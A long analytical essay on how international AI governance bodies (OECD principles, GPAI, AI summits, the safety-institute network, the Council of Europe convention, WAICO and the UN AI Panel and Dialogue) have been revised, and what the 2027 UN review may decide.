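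The InterAcademy Council also thought the chair's limit of two six-year terms was too long, and recommended that each chair serve for only one assessment. Rajendra Pachauri, chair since 2002, stayed until 2015. The recommendation might have been easier to apply before an election than in the middle of a chair's second term.

The process took just over two years, from the request for an audit to the last rules on conflicts of interest. This was fast compared with reforms to the UN Charter or the IMF, partly because the panel could change its procedures without any parliament ratifying the changes. Reforms to the UN Panel would not need ratification either.

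### Did deadlines lead to redesign?

The Internet Governance Forum fits the first expectation well. The Assembly has decided on its mandate three times, each time renewing it on schedule and leaving most of the redesign for later. This is limited evidence, because the forum costs little to run, cannot make binding decisions and had many supporters. Governments might be less willing to renew a body that restricted their companies.

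The quota reviews are a different kind of deadline, because the IMF continues whether or not its members agree. Of the last three reviews, only the one after the financial crisis shifted votes. The Charter's 1955 deadline also led to no redesign. The 1963 enlargement and the IPCC reforms happened without a deadline. Dozens of new UN members pressed for the enlargement, and an embarrassing mistake created pressure for the IPCC reforms. This supports the view of Colgan and colleagues that institutions change mainly after shocks, although the decolonization that produced the new UN members was more gradual than an oil crisis.

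Still, deadlines gave reformers some leverage. China's complaints mattered more in 2009 than they would have if the forum had already been permanent, and they helped bring about the working group. Part of the problem was that the Assembly renewed the forum before the group had proposed any improvements. The Assembly could have renewed the forum for a year and made a longer term depend on the group's proposals. Staff may leave during a short extension if they don't know whether they will have jobs, but it would have given critics a reason to agree on specific changes.

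### Who resisted losing votes?

States have defended their vetoes effectively. No amendment to the UN Charter has touched the veto of the permanent members, and no IMF quota review has brought the American voting share down to 15%, where the United States would lose its veto. In both bodies, a state can veto a change that would take its veto away.

Some states have accepted a smaller share of the votes. The Security Council's permanent members went from holding five of eleven seats to five of fifteen, and European governments accepted a smaller role at the IMF in 2010. The United States lost only about 0.2 percentage points of its voting share in the 2010 reform and kept its veto, yet it delayed the reform for years. Many of the objections in Congress concerned the fund's lending and the cost to taxpayers. A state may therefore hold up a reform that hardly affects its power because its legislature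 has other priorities or wants something in return.

The IPCC's case suggests that governments also guard forms of control other than votes. Its member governments accepted stricter rules for scientists more readily than a stronger manager. This may be because they were reluctant to share control, but the IPCC cited UN practice as its reason for continuing to appoint the head of its secretariat.

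For AI bodies, the initial voting rules may matter more than the procedure for revising them. If states received votes in proportion to their computing power, a country whose share later fell would have good reason to block a reallocation. Founders could try to prevent this by having votes recalculated automatically at fixed intervals, using a published formula. The IMF has a quota formula, but its members treat the result only as a guide for negotiation.

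## How the AI bodies have been changed so far

Most of the AI bodies have no votes or quotas to redistribute, and few are based on a treaty, so their members can change them far more easily than they could change the UN Charter or the IMF. Since 2023, governments have rewritten the OECD's principles, merged two bodies, renamed a network, founded new bodies, and changed the purpose of a summit series with almost every new host. It is less clear whether they made any of these changes because a planned review had found a fault, or because new governments and hosts wanted something different.

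### The OECD's principles

The OECD's AI principles are part of a recommendation, which is not legally binding but which governments have promised to work toward. The OECD's council adopts recommendations by mutual agreement. A member that abstains does not stop the others from adopting the text, but is not covered by it. Revisions do not need to be ratified.

The council adopted the principles in May 2019 and first revised them on 8 November 2023, when it replaced the definition of an AI system. The old definition covered systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives defined by humans. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released eleven months earlier, did not fit this definition well because it mainly produces text, and much of what it aims at comes from its training rather than from a stated objective. The new definition added "content" as an output and covered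 implicit as well as explicit objectives. It also stated that some systems continue to adapt after release.

No review was scheduled for November 2023, but the European Union was about to finish its AI Act, and its negotiators wanted a definition of AI that other countries shared.

A wider revision followed on 3 May 2024, this time from a planned review. The 2019 text had required an OECD committee to report within five years on how governments were applying the principles. The revised principles call for ways to override, repair or safely shut down systems that risk causing undue harm. They also address disinformation and environmental damage, and encourage governments to make their AI rules compatible with one another.

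The OECD's is the clearest case among the AI bodies of a scheduled review that led to reform, though it was a fairly easy one. Generative AI would have put pressure on the OECD to act in any year, and the council mostly added aims that no member had a strong reason to oppose.

The revision also set a new schedule, which requires the committee to report again within five years, by May 2029, and at least every ten years after that. The OECD can act sooner, as it did when it changed the definition. Even so, a ten-year limit is a strange choice for AI, because subjects that change faster should be reviewed more often.

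The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention also adopted the new definition, with small differences in wording, and both are much harder to change. If the OECD corrects its definition again, neither text will change automatically. The EU would have to pass new legislation, and the parties to the convention would have to amend it or agree on a new interpretation. Drafters who borrow a definition from a body that can revise it quickly could refer to that body's current version instead of copying the words, but their parliaments would then be accepting future changes in advance.

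### How GPAI joined the OECD

In 2018, Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI modeled partly on the IPCC. The United States was reluctant and joined only in 2020. By then the plan had become a looser partnership, GPAI, in which experts worked on practical projects with support from centers in Montreal and Paris. It started in June 2020 with fifteen members, including the European Union, and the OECD hosted its secretariat.

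At a meeting in New Delhi on 3 July 2024, GPAI's members and the OECD countries agreed to combine GPAI with the OECD's AI work. The merged partnership kept the GPAI name and had 44 members. Countries outside the OECD, such as India and Brazil, took part on equal terms.

The main reason for the merger was duplication, as two groups of experts with staff at the same organization had been studying similar questions for many of the same governments. It came out of negotiations among those governments rather than a set review procedure.

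The merger was also unusually easy. GPAI had no founding treaty, so no parliament had to ratify anything, and its members already supported the OECD's principles. In the coding by Guey and colleagues, GPAI and the OECD principles have the same scores for breadth of membership, formal structure, and balance between rights and development. They differ only in their emphasis on closing the gap between rich and poor countries, where GPAI scores 1 out of 2 and the OECD principles score 0. Few pairs of AI bodies have so much in common, so the ease of this merger gives little reason to expect others.

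### Summits that change with their hosts

The AI summits have no charter, secretariat or fixed membership. Each host chooses the name, the guests and most of the agenda, with these results so far:

| Summit | Official name | Main outputs | Support for the final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Declaration on the risks of advanced AI; plan for a scientific report | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
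| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety commitments by 16 companies; plan to link national safety institutes | 10 countries and the EU for the leaders' declaration |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI; a foundation for AI in the public interest | About 60 signatories, including China but not the United States or Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Broad declaration on sharing AI's benefits; company commitments on usage data and testing in more languages | More than 80 countries and organizations, including the United States, China and Britain |

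Britain designed the first summit around extreme risks from the most advanced models. South Korea kept that subject and added innovation and inclusion. Guey and colleagues coded the emphasis on development as 0 at Bletchley and 1 at Seoul, six months later.

France then dropped "safety" from the name and gave more attention to investment, jobs and energy. US Vice President JD Vance told the Paris meeting that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the statement. Both countries signed India's statement a year later, which stressed voluntary cooperation. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027 and, like earlier hosts, will be able to set its own priorities.

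This freedom lets a summit take up a new subject within months, and it lets a government that dislikes one year's agenda avoid it without leaving an organization.

But a new host also has no duty to follow up on the last host's agreements. At Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, explaining which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do if a model came close to them. Several did so. The Paris summit had no procedure for checking which companies had kept the promise or whether the frameworks were any good, though a standing agenda item would have been enough to provide one.

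The most durable results of the early summits were the scientific report and the network of institutes. People work on both between summits, and both continued after the hosts moved on to other subjects, but the change in politics affected the network.

### The network of safety institutes

The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. It connected institutes or offices from nine countries and the European Union to develop shared methods for testing advanced AI.

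The network's two most prominent members soon changed. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to stress crime and national security. In June, the Trump administration turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). That December, the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The change did not come from a scheduled review, and no treaty or charter prevented it.

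The new name does not necessarily mean new work, since measurement and evaluation had been central to the network from the start. A neutral technical name may also have made it easier for the United States to stay. The members had already updated the work itself, moving from joint tests of models' answers in several languages to tests of AI agents in 2025. But making AI safer is no longer an aim stated in the network's name, so future members could more easily spend their time on measurements that serve only industry.

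National decisions can also change what a member is able to contribute. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that CAISI agreed in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release, having made similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. In June, a US executive order created a separate voluntary scheme that lets developers give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. The order put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gave CAISI's parent agency only a consultative role. It is unclear whether the scheme will connect to CAISI's testing.

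The other members of the network had no say in this, although the American institute is the one closest to most of the leading developers. Participants in a dialogue that Tanner and colleagues prepared in July 2026 generally agreed that independent evaluation should extend beyond the safety institutes, which would make testing less dependent on any one government.

### The G7's reporting framework

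The G7's Hiroshima process produced its principles and code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023. The governments described the principles as a "living document", which implies that they can be revised but does not specify who should start a revision or when.

Reporting developed the most. The code originally gave companies no common way to show that they were following it. The OECD tested a questionnaire in 2024 and opened a permanent, voluntary version in February 2025, and about twenty organizations soon published their answers. Companies describe how they identify risks, test their models and protect them from theft.

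An update to the framework followed in May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers. But when the G7 leaders met in Évian the next month, their texts did not mention the Hiroshima process, according to Tanner and colleagues. The leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on children's online safety, and discussed AI supply chains and sharing information about incidents. France also invited the heads of several AI companies to lunch.

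The omission shows that officials can keep revising the technical part of an informal process without much attention from their leaders. One omission does not show that the process is fading, because the G7's chair changes every year and each chair has its own interests. But if leaders pay little attention, companies may see less reason to fill in the questionnaire, and the process could lapse without anyone deciding to end it.

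### A treaty that nobody can yet amend

The Council of Europe's convention has the most complete revision procedures of the AI texts concluded before WAICO. Article 23 creates a conference of the parties, which can recommend how to interpret the convention, exchange information about new technology and consider amendments. The article sets no interval between meetings. The Council's Secretary General calls one whenever necessary, and must do so if a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers asks. Under Article 24, each party reports on its own conduct within two years of joining and periodically after that.

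Amendment is much harder. Article 28 lets any party, the Committee of Ministers or the conference propose a change. The conference gives its opinion on changes proposed by a party or the Committee, and the Committee then decides whether to approve the text. An approved amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. With ten parties, any one of ten parliaments could hold it up, and each new party adds another possible veto.

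The drafters reduced the need for amendments by keeping the obligations general. For instance, the convention requires governments to assess AI's risks to human rights but doesn't prescribe a test or a threshold. The conference can therefore do a lot by interpreting the text, but it could not add a precise duty that way.

None of these procedures works until the convention is in force, which requires five ratifications. The Council opened it for signature in September 2024, and in June 2025 the European Commission proposed in its *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) that the EU become a party. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, wrote after the WAICO ceremony of July 2026 that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed the convention and none had ratified it. If his count is right, the best-equipped review procedure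 in the field had produced no reviews almost two years after the first signatures.

### More frequent scientific reports

The governments at Bletchley asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead a report on what researchers know about the risks of advanced AI. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025, with contributions from about a hundred experts. Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated members of its advisory panel.

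The writers planned a full report each year but soon found that this was too slow. In October 2025, eight and a half months after the first full report, they published a short "key update" on new capabilities and their risks. A second update, on technical safeguards, followed in November, less than six weeks after the first. The second full report came out in February 2026.

Bengio and the other writers could do this without a new declaration or a vote, because the report imposes no obligations on governments. A short update covers fewer subjects, and outside experts have less time to check it. But for a question such as whether models have become better at finding flaws in software, an imperfect answer in October is probably more useful than a thorough one in February.

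Bengio also co-chairs the UN Panel, so he now leads or co-leads two scientific reports that were created separately. This may help them avoid contradicting each other. Tanner and colleagues record that participants in the July dialogue thought different forums were converging in their view of AI's risks, partly because of the two reports. But if both reports rely on similar people and studies, agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

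### How WAICO will make decisions

WAICO is the most ambitious of the recent additions. Its founding agreement, as Magliveras describes it, creates a Secretariat and a Council in which member states make decisions. The organization deals only with civilian AI. Its tasks include helping countries develop AI skills, coordinating their rules and technical standards, and encouraging an open-source ecosystem.

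The Council meets in plenary at least once a year and tries to decide by consensus. If every effort to reach consensus fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. At least two-thirds of all members must attend. The number of votes a proposal needs therefore depends on how many states belong and how many turn up:

| Members | Minimum attendance | Votes needed at minimum attendance | Votes needed if all attend |
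|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

The table assumes that everyone present votes. Magliveras gives 13 votes for an organization of 29 and one vote for an organization of three, apparently by rounding down. But two-thirds of 20 is 13⅓, so 13 votes would fall short, and one vote out of two is only half.

Abstentions could lower the number of votes needed to pass a decision. In UN practice, a state that abstains does not count as voting. If WAICO does the same, and only two members of a three-member organization are present, one could pass a decision alone while the other abstained.

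With WAICO at 38 members, a thinly attended session could make a decision with the votes of fewer than half of them. Thirteen opponents can prevent this, either by voting against the proposal when all 38 members attend or by staying away, which leaves the session unable to decide anything. No single state can block a decision, not even China, which proposed the organization and hosts it. This makes WAICO's voting rule more favorable to reform than those of the UN Charter, the IMF or the Council of Europe's convention. Members can still choose never to use the fallback, as the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention did at their reviews.

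The agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. China's lawmakers ratified it in November 2026 and Russia's government accepted it the same month, so a third state might be enough to bring it into force. Magliveras worries that WAICO could begin with very few members and that its future would be in doubt if few others followed. The Council also still has to adopt its rules of procedure and financial regulations, decide what the chairperson does, and set each member's contribution. If it meets early, three or four states could make these choices for everyone who joins later, and the newcomers would need a two-thirds majority to reverse them. The first members could avoid this by adopting only provisional rules until, say, twenty states have joined.

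Money could become another source of influence. Members' contributions to WAICO follow the Universal Postal Union's contribution classes, adjusted for each country's wealth. WAICO may also accept money from companies, individuals and other governments if the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organization's purposes. Paying more does not give a member more voting power, but a body that relied heavily on a few donors might find it hard to adopt rules they disliked.

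Several later changes would be simple. For example, the Council can create subsidiary bodies, so it could set up a committee on testing methods without amending the agreement. Work on military AI would require an amendment because the agreement excludes it.

Magliveras covers the articles on decisions, finance, membership, entry into force and withdrawal, but mentions no article on amendment or periodic review. If the agreement has no amendment clause, the general law of treaties applies, and the parties could amend the agreement only by concluding a further one, which would bind only the states that joined it. That would be a poor arrangement for an organization, since its members could end up working under two versions of its charter.

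A dissatisfied member can leave by giving at least a year's notice, but must still pay what it owes. If a few large contributors threatened to leave, the others would have a year to offer changes.

### Where WAICO fits among fifteen instruments

In June 2026, before any state had signed the WAICO agreement, Guey and colleagues tried to determine whether WAICO would compete with the existing bodies or fill a gap they had left. They coded fifteen AI instruments and institutions from their public documents.

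They placed each one on two main scales. Breadth of membership runs from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body open to every state. Orientation is the index that weighs sovereignty, development and openness against rights and safety. Each of these five elements scores 0, 0.5 or 1, so orientation can range from −2 to +3. A third scale measures how much weight a text gives to closing the gap in AI between rich and poor countries, from 0 to 2. Some of the results are:

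| Instrument or body | Orientation | Breadth | Emphasis on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 2 |
| Statement by the BRICS group of emerging economies | +2.0 | 0.40 | 2 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 | +1.5 | 1.00 | 2 |
| UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 2 |
| UN Panel and UN Dialogue | 0.0 | 1.00 | 2 |
| Network of institutes | −1.0 | 0.25 | 0 |
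| Council of Europe convention | −1.5 | 0.40 | 0 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 0 |

None of the eight Western or like-minded instruments scores more than 1 for development, while six of the other seven score 2. Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would combine open membership with a focus on sovereignty and development, which only China's own 2023 initiative already does.

The study's figures suggest that UNESCO's recommendation already fills part of the gap in the existing order. It is as open as China's initiative, puts as much weight on development, and scores +1.0 for orientation. If a coder judged one of its elements half a point differently, it would match China's initiative. The study did not test whether a second coder would assign the same scores. But UNESCO is a much older organization with many other tasks, so WAICO could still be the first body founded for this purpose.

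The sample has other weaknesses. It covers fifteen of more than a hundred cases, and counts GPAI and the OECD principles separately although GPAI and the OECD's AI work merged in 2024. Most importantly, the paper compares a statement of China's intentions with texts that other governments had already negotiated, and founders tend to promise more than they later agree to.

WAICO's score of 1 out of 5 for formal structure is out of date because it predates the signed agreement. WAICO now has a charter, voting rules and a list of founding members, which would give it at least 3, the same as the UN bodies. It would reach 5 once its secretariat and budget exist in practice.

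Guey and colleagues also predicted that WAICO would set no political condition for membership. That prediction has held, since Article 10 of the agreement opens WAICO to all states, although the Council must approve each application. They expected most members to be developing countries from outside the Western-led bodies. The first 29 signatories included Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), and Fudan University names Brunei, Togo, Sudan, Georgia and Dominica among those that signed two weeks later.

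Their third prediction, that WAICO and GPAI would share few members, has mostly held, but some governments evidently see no need to choose between the two camps. Brazil and Serbia, both GPAI members, signed the WAICO agreement, as Magliveras notes. Kenya also signed, and it is a founding member of the network of institutes. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals for AI, only weeks before it signed up to WAICO.

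These overlaps support a less hostile reading of WAICO. Guey and colleagues think developing countries will most likely use it to agree on common positions to take to larger forums. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said in November that it would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, Xinhua reported. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called it a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Tanner and colleagues are warier and describe a Chinese ambition to build an alternative institutional structure. How WAICO uses its power to coordinate technical standards will be a good test of these views. If its standards differ from those that Western governments use, companies may have to test the same model twice.

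### Reviews, renamings and rivals

Six changes to the older bodies have reasonably clear causes:

| Change | Who decided | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| OECD definition, 2023 | OECD council | Generative AI and the EU's pending law |
| OECD principles, 2024 | OECD council | The scheduled five-year report, and generative AI |
| GPAI's merger, 2024 | Member governments | Duplicated work |
| Summit names and agendas, 2024 to 2026 | Each host | The host's priorities |
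| Updates to the safety report, 2025 | Bengio and the other writers | The speed of AI progress |
| The network's new name, 2025 | Participating governments | New priorities in Washington and London |

Only one of the six changes came from a scheduled review, but hardly any of these bodies had a review clause, so this does not show that such clauses fail for AI. The summits and the network never adopted a review schedule, and the Council of Europe's conference cannot meet until the convention is in force. The OECD's five-year review is the only clear case of one that fell due, and it led to a reform on time.

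Experts and officials revised definitions, tests and reports mainly because AI had changed, while political leaders changed names and agendas mainly because their priorities differed from their predecessors'. The political changes were just as quick, because the rules that let members of an informal body respond to a new technology within months also let them drop a difficult subject in that time. Supporters of informal bodies tend to overlook this drawback. A fixed review would not stop members from dropping a subject, but they would at least have to explain in public what they were giving up.

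Governments have also preferred creating new bodies to expanding old ones. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the United States launched Pax Silica, 29 states signed the WAICO agreement, and the UN's telecommunications agency helped set up a commission of about 44 political leaders, agency heads and technology executives. Of the older bodies, only GPAI no longer exists separately.

For some states, creating a new body was the only practical route. Russia and Iran could hardly join a partnership that requires shared democratic values, and they had no vote to change that requirement. The political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane call this competitive regime creation, in which dissatisfied states build a new institution to challenge the rules of existing ones. It quickly gives excluded countries a voice but leaves the old rules as they were. If governments later want one limit on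 dangerous AI to apply everywhere, they will have to get it through WAICO's Council as well as the Western-led bodies, and each body will have its own procedure for changing the limit.

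## The 2027 review of the United Nations AI panel and dialogue

After the OECD's review, the next scheduled review of an AI body is that of the UN Panel and the UN Dialogue. The General Assembly may decide their future in the session that opens in September 2027. This will be a harder test than the OECD's because governments will discuss whether the two bodies should continue at all, and the United States has already called both an overreach.

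### What the founding resolution allows

Resolution 79/325 gives the Panel and the Dialogue narrow, non-military tasks. The UN General Assembly wanted the yearly report by the Panel's 40 experts to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The experts may therefore write that current tests miss certain dangerous AI abilities, but they may not recommend that governments require better tests. The Dialogue's two co-chairs summarize the discussion after each two-day meeting.

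Several rules protect the Panel's independence. Its experts must disclose conflicts of interest, no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Funding for the Panel and the Dialogue is less secure, because the UN has to support both from its existing resources. The resolution encourages states, companies and foundations to add voluntary contributions, which must be public.

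### Would silence end the two bodies?

Under paragraph 12 of the resolution, the continuation of the two bodies' terms of reference "may be considered and decided upon" by the Assembly at its 82nd session, during the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. The Compact is a framework for international cooperation on digital technology that UN members adopted in September 2024.

The word "may" allows a decision but does not require one. "Continuation" suggests that the terms of reference could otherwise expire, but the paragraph sets no expiry date, so it is not a true sunset clause.

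Other parts of the resolution suggest that the bodies would continue if the Assembly did nothing. The Assembly decided to convene the Dialogue annually without naming a final year, and the three-year term applies only to the Panel's members. In addition, mandates without an end date stay valid under the UN80 resolution.

Experts in the July 2026 discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize read the resolution differently. They thought the Panel had a three-year remit and the Dialogue had a mandate to meet only once more. The resolution names host events only for 2026 and 2027, but it specifies that the Dialogue will "initially" take place alongside them, which implies later meetings. Without a decision to renew them, both bodies would probably still exist in law.

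Without further action by the General Assembly, the work of both bodies could stop. The Dialogue would have no host event for 2028, and the Panel would have no members after 11 February 2029, when all 40 terms end. The first selection took 170 days from the founding resolution to the appointments. At that pace, the next selection would have to begin by late August 2028, shortly before the Assembly's 82nd session closes. The Assembly could avoid a gap by extending some of the terms, which would also keep a few experienced members on the next Panel.

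### How negotiators rewrote the clause

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the resolution. The second revised draft before the UN General Assembly, from June 2025, provided that the Panel and the Dialogue "shall be reviewed". The third draft, which the UN General Assembly's negotiators received on 24 June, replaced this with the optional decision on continuation. The fourth draft, put to the UN General Assembly's members on 17 July, kept the new clause but changed a related paragraph about a joint text on AI governance:

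| Version | Future of the two bodies | Joint text on AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| Second draft, June | A review is compulsory | A chapter on AI in the Compact review |
| Third draft, 24 June | The Assembly may decide on continuation | A separate resolution, adopted before the review |
| Fourth draft, 17 July | The same | A negotiated declaration that other groups could endorse |
| Final text, 26 August | The same | "Common understandings" agreed in consultations among governments |

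The final wording dropped the June wording's guarantee of a review and added a possible result. A government that wants to improve the two bodies can therefore no longer insist on a review, while one that wants to close them now has an agreed occasion to propose it. The change may have been a compromise between supporters of a fixed term and those of a permanent mandate, but the drafts contain no explanation.

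The joint text became weaker after the third draft. A resolution would have been a formal decision of the Assembly, but "common understandings" can be much less than that and are only an input to the review.

### The first cycle

The Assembly adopted the final text of the AI resolution without a vote. At the same meeting, the United States demanded a vote on a routine resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics and was the only country to oppose it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The United States could also have demanded a vote on the AI resolution but did not.

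Less than six months later, the United States took a harder line. On 12 February 2026, it requested a recorded vote on the 40 experts the Secretary-General had recommended for the Panel. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine supported the Panel itself but objected to Russia's nominee, citing the nominee's links with Russian institutions, including work managing a large state-owned bank.

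The Panel published its preliminary report in July, less than five months after the appointments. Its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented evidence but did not recommend policies. Tanner and colleagues report that the co-chairs thought recommendations would politicize the Panel's work.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, and more than 60 ministers were present, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The organizers received over 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Only governments gave the top rank to capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack computing power, skills and institutions. Most other groups put safety first.

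The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's office for digital technologies, lists four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI has great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks.
- Gaps in infrastructure, data and skills determine which countries benefit, so poorer ones need investment and cooperation.
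- Governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Almost any government could accept these points without changing its policies. The co-chairs also acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes. The 2027 review would have to settle at least some of those differences.

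On 16 October, the Assembly's president named two UN ambassadors, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, as the next co-chairs. The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with a new annual report from the Panel. The Compact review is due about four months later.

### What "common understandings" could contain

Under paragraph 8, Williams and Cha must hold consultations among governments to agree on common understandings about the priorities for international AI governance, which the first co-chairs did not have to do. They must take other groups' contributions into account, but only governments take part in the agreement. The paragraph sets no voting rule, so the co-chairs will probably seek consensus. The result will not be legally binding, but it will matter more than the Geneva summary, which the first co-chairs wrote on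 their own responsibility.

In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), legal scholars Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns looked for common ground in the statements from Geneva. They report that the EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law, while Japan, Türkiye and the main group of developing countries did not mention human rights. The first co-chairs had nevertheless listed human rights as an area of convergence.

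A government may support an idea even if a statement it joins doesn't mention it. Uruguay delivered the developing countries' joint statement, which left out human rights, but mentioned human rights in its own statement. Members of a bloc may have been unable to agree on the wording. But many more governments will have to agree on the wording of the common understandings.

Ayalew and colleagues consider universal access to AI technology the most promising subject, because it came up repeatedly and fits the UN's work on development. They found very little in the statements about where governments could address AI's risks to peace and security. An agreement on access alone could be valuable, but it would do little to slow a race between developers or close the gap the Panel described between capabilities and safeguards.

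### A broad or a narrow review

The decision on the Panel and the Dialogue is a small part of the Compact review, which also covers subjects like internet access and data. The United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 13* describes a high-level meeting based on a progress report by the Secretary-General. Before September 2027, the Assembly's president is to appoint two co-facilitators to lead consultations on how the meeting will work.

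Schoemaker (2026), of the United Nations University, argues in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* that the review's scope may matter more than any later vote. A narrow review would check progress on the Compact's own paragraphs, while a broad one would also examine the arrangements that have developed around it, including WAICO, the G7 code, the OECD principles and the American supply-chain initiative Pax Silica. Each chooses its own members, so the review is the one place where every affected country could assess them together. Schoemaker warns that the scope may be fixed before the next Secretary-General takes office on 1 January 2027.

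A broad review could reveal conflicts between bodies, such as two incompatible sets of technical standards, but the Assembly cannot change the OECD's principles or WAICO's charter, so it could only recommend corrections. A broad review would also leave governments less time for the UN's own bodies, and a dispute over Pax Silica could delay a decision on the Panel. Governments could reduce this risk by deciding the future of the Panel and the Dialogue in a separate resolution.

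The 2027 meeting may have a somewhat wider scope. At last December's review of the UN's older internet agreements, governments encouraged it to consider how well those agreements and the Compact fit together, according to IISD, a research institute.

### Scientific independence and political control

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes a second dispute, over government influence on the Panel. Developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the Panel's administration and a larger one in nominating its experts. Developed countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. As part of this bargaining, the fourth draft dropped a requirement to give governments' nominations due consideration, and the final text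 restored it.

Oweke compares the UN Panel with the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity. In both, governments help choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summaries. A government that has approved a finding cannot easily dismiss it later. But the IPCC takes six or seven years to complete a cycle of reports, and disputes over approval have made its work harder. The UN Panel reports every year without asking governments to approve the text, so it is faster, but governments can more easily ignore findings they dislike.

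The resolution also leaves out how the Panel should adopt its rules of procedure. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. When the Assembly appointed the experts, Britain urged them to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those rules. The 2027 review could make publication compulsory without giving governments control over the findings. This would also help with worries about industry influence, since four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies.

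### What governments have asked for

The Group of 77 and China, the developing countries' bloc, is the Dialogue's largest group of supporters. In January 2026, it asked for a "strong intergovernmental foundation" so that states' priorities would be central to the results (Group of 77, 2026). In April, it requested more speaking time for governments, more contact with the Panel's experts and money for delegates' travel. It also asked the organizers to avoid overlapping sessions, because many of its delegations are small.

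By July, the Group of 77 was treating the Dialogue as a lasting institution. It wanted the Dialogue to become the main UN platform for turning AI policy into practical help, with capacity-building as a permanent part of the work. In the passage on the UN80 reforms in its September *Ministerial Declaration* (2026), the Group insisted that the body that created a mandate should be the one to review it. For the Panel and the Dialogue, that body is the General Assembly, where developing countries hold about two-thirds of the votes.

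China wants the UN to be the "main channel" for AI governance, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). Its ambassador in Geneva stressed capacity-building and each country's right to choose AI products without having to take sides. In February, China urged the Panel to make capacity-building a core issue. China has also founded WAICO, so it would not depend on the Dialogue to advance these aims.

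The European Union supports both bodies and has repeatedly asked for an independent Panel. In Geneva, it said that involving companies, researchers and campaigners in the Dialogue was as important as gathering all UN members (EEAS, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). This conflicts with the developing countries' wish for a more intergovernmental Dialogue. The two sides could still agree to keep both bodies, since both accepted the 2025 resolution.

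The United States opposes the UN effort in principle. White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the New Delhi summit in February, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). But Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms,’* (2026) reported a more flexible position in June, and an American official spoke in Geneva about adoption and economic growth. The United States might therefore tolerate a forum that exchanges information, especially about specific harms, but vote against one that sets standards.

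### Can a forum open to every state keep pace?

The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the Dialogue's main difficulty is that including every country makes it legitimate but also makes it hard to agree on more than the lowest common denominator. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize doubted that the Assembly would achieve much of substance unless the United States and China cooperated on particular problems, such as responding to incidents involving openly available models. One speaker thought the UN could best help by coordinating other institutions instead of creating new frameworks.

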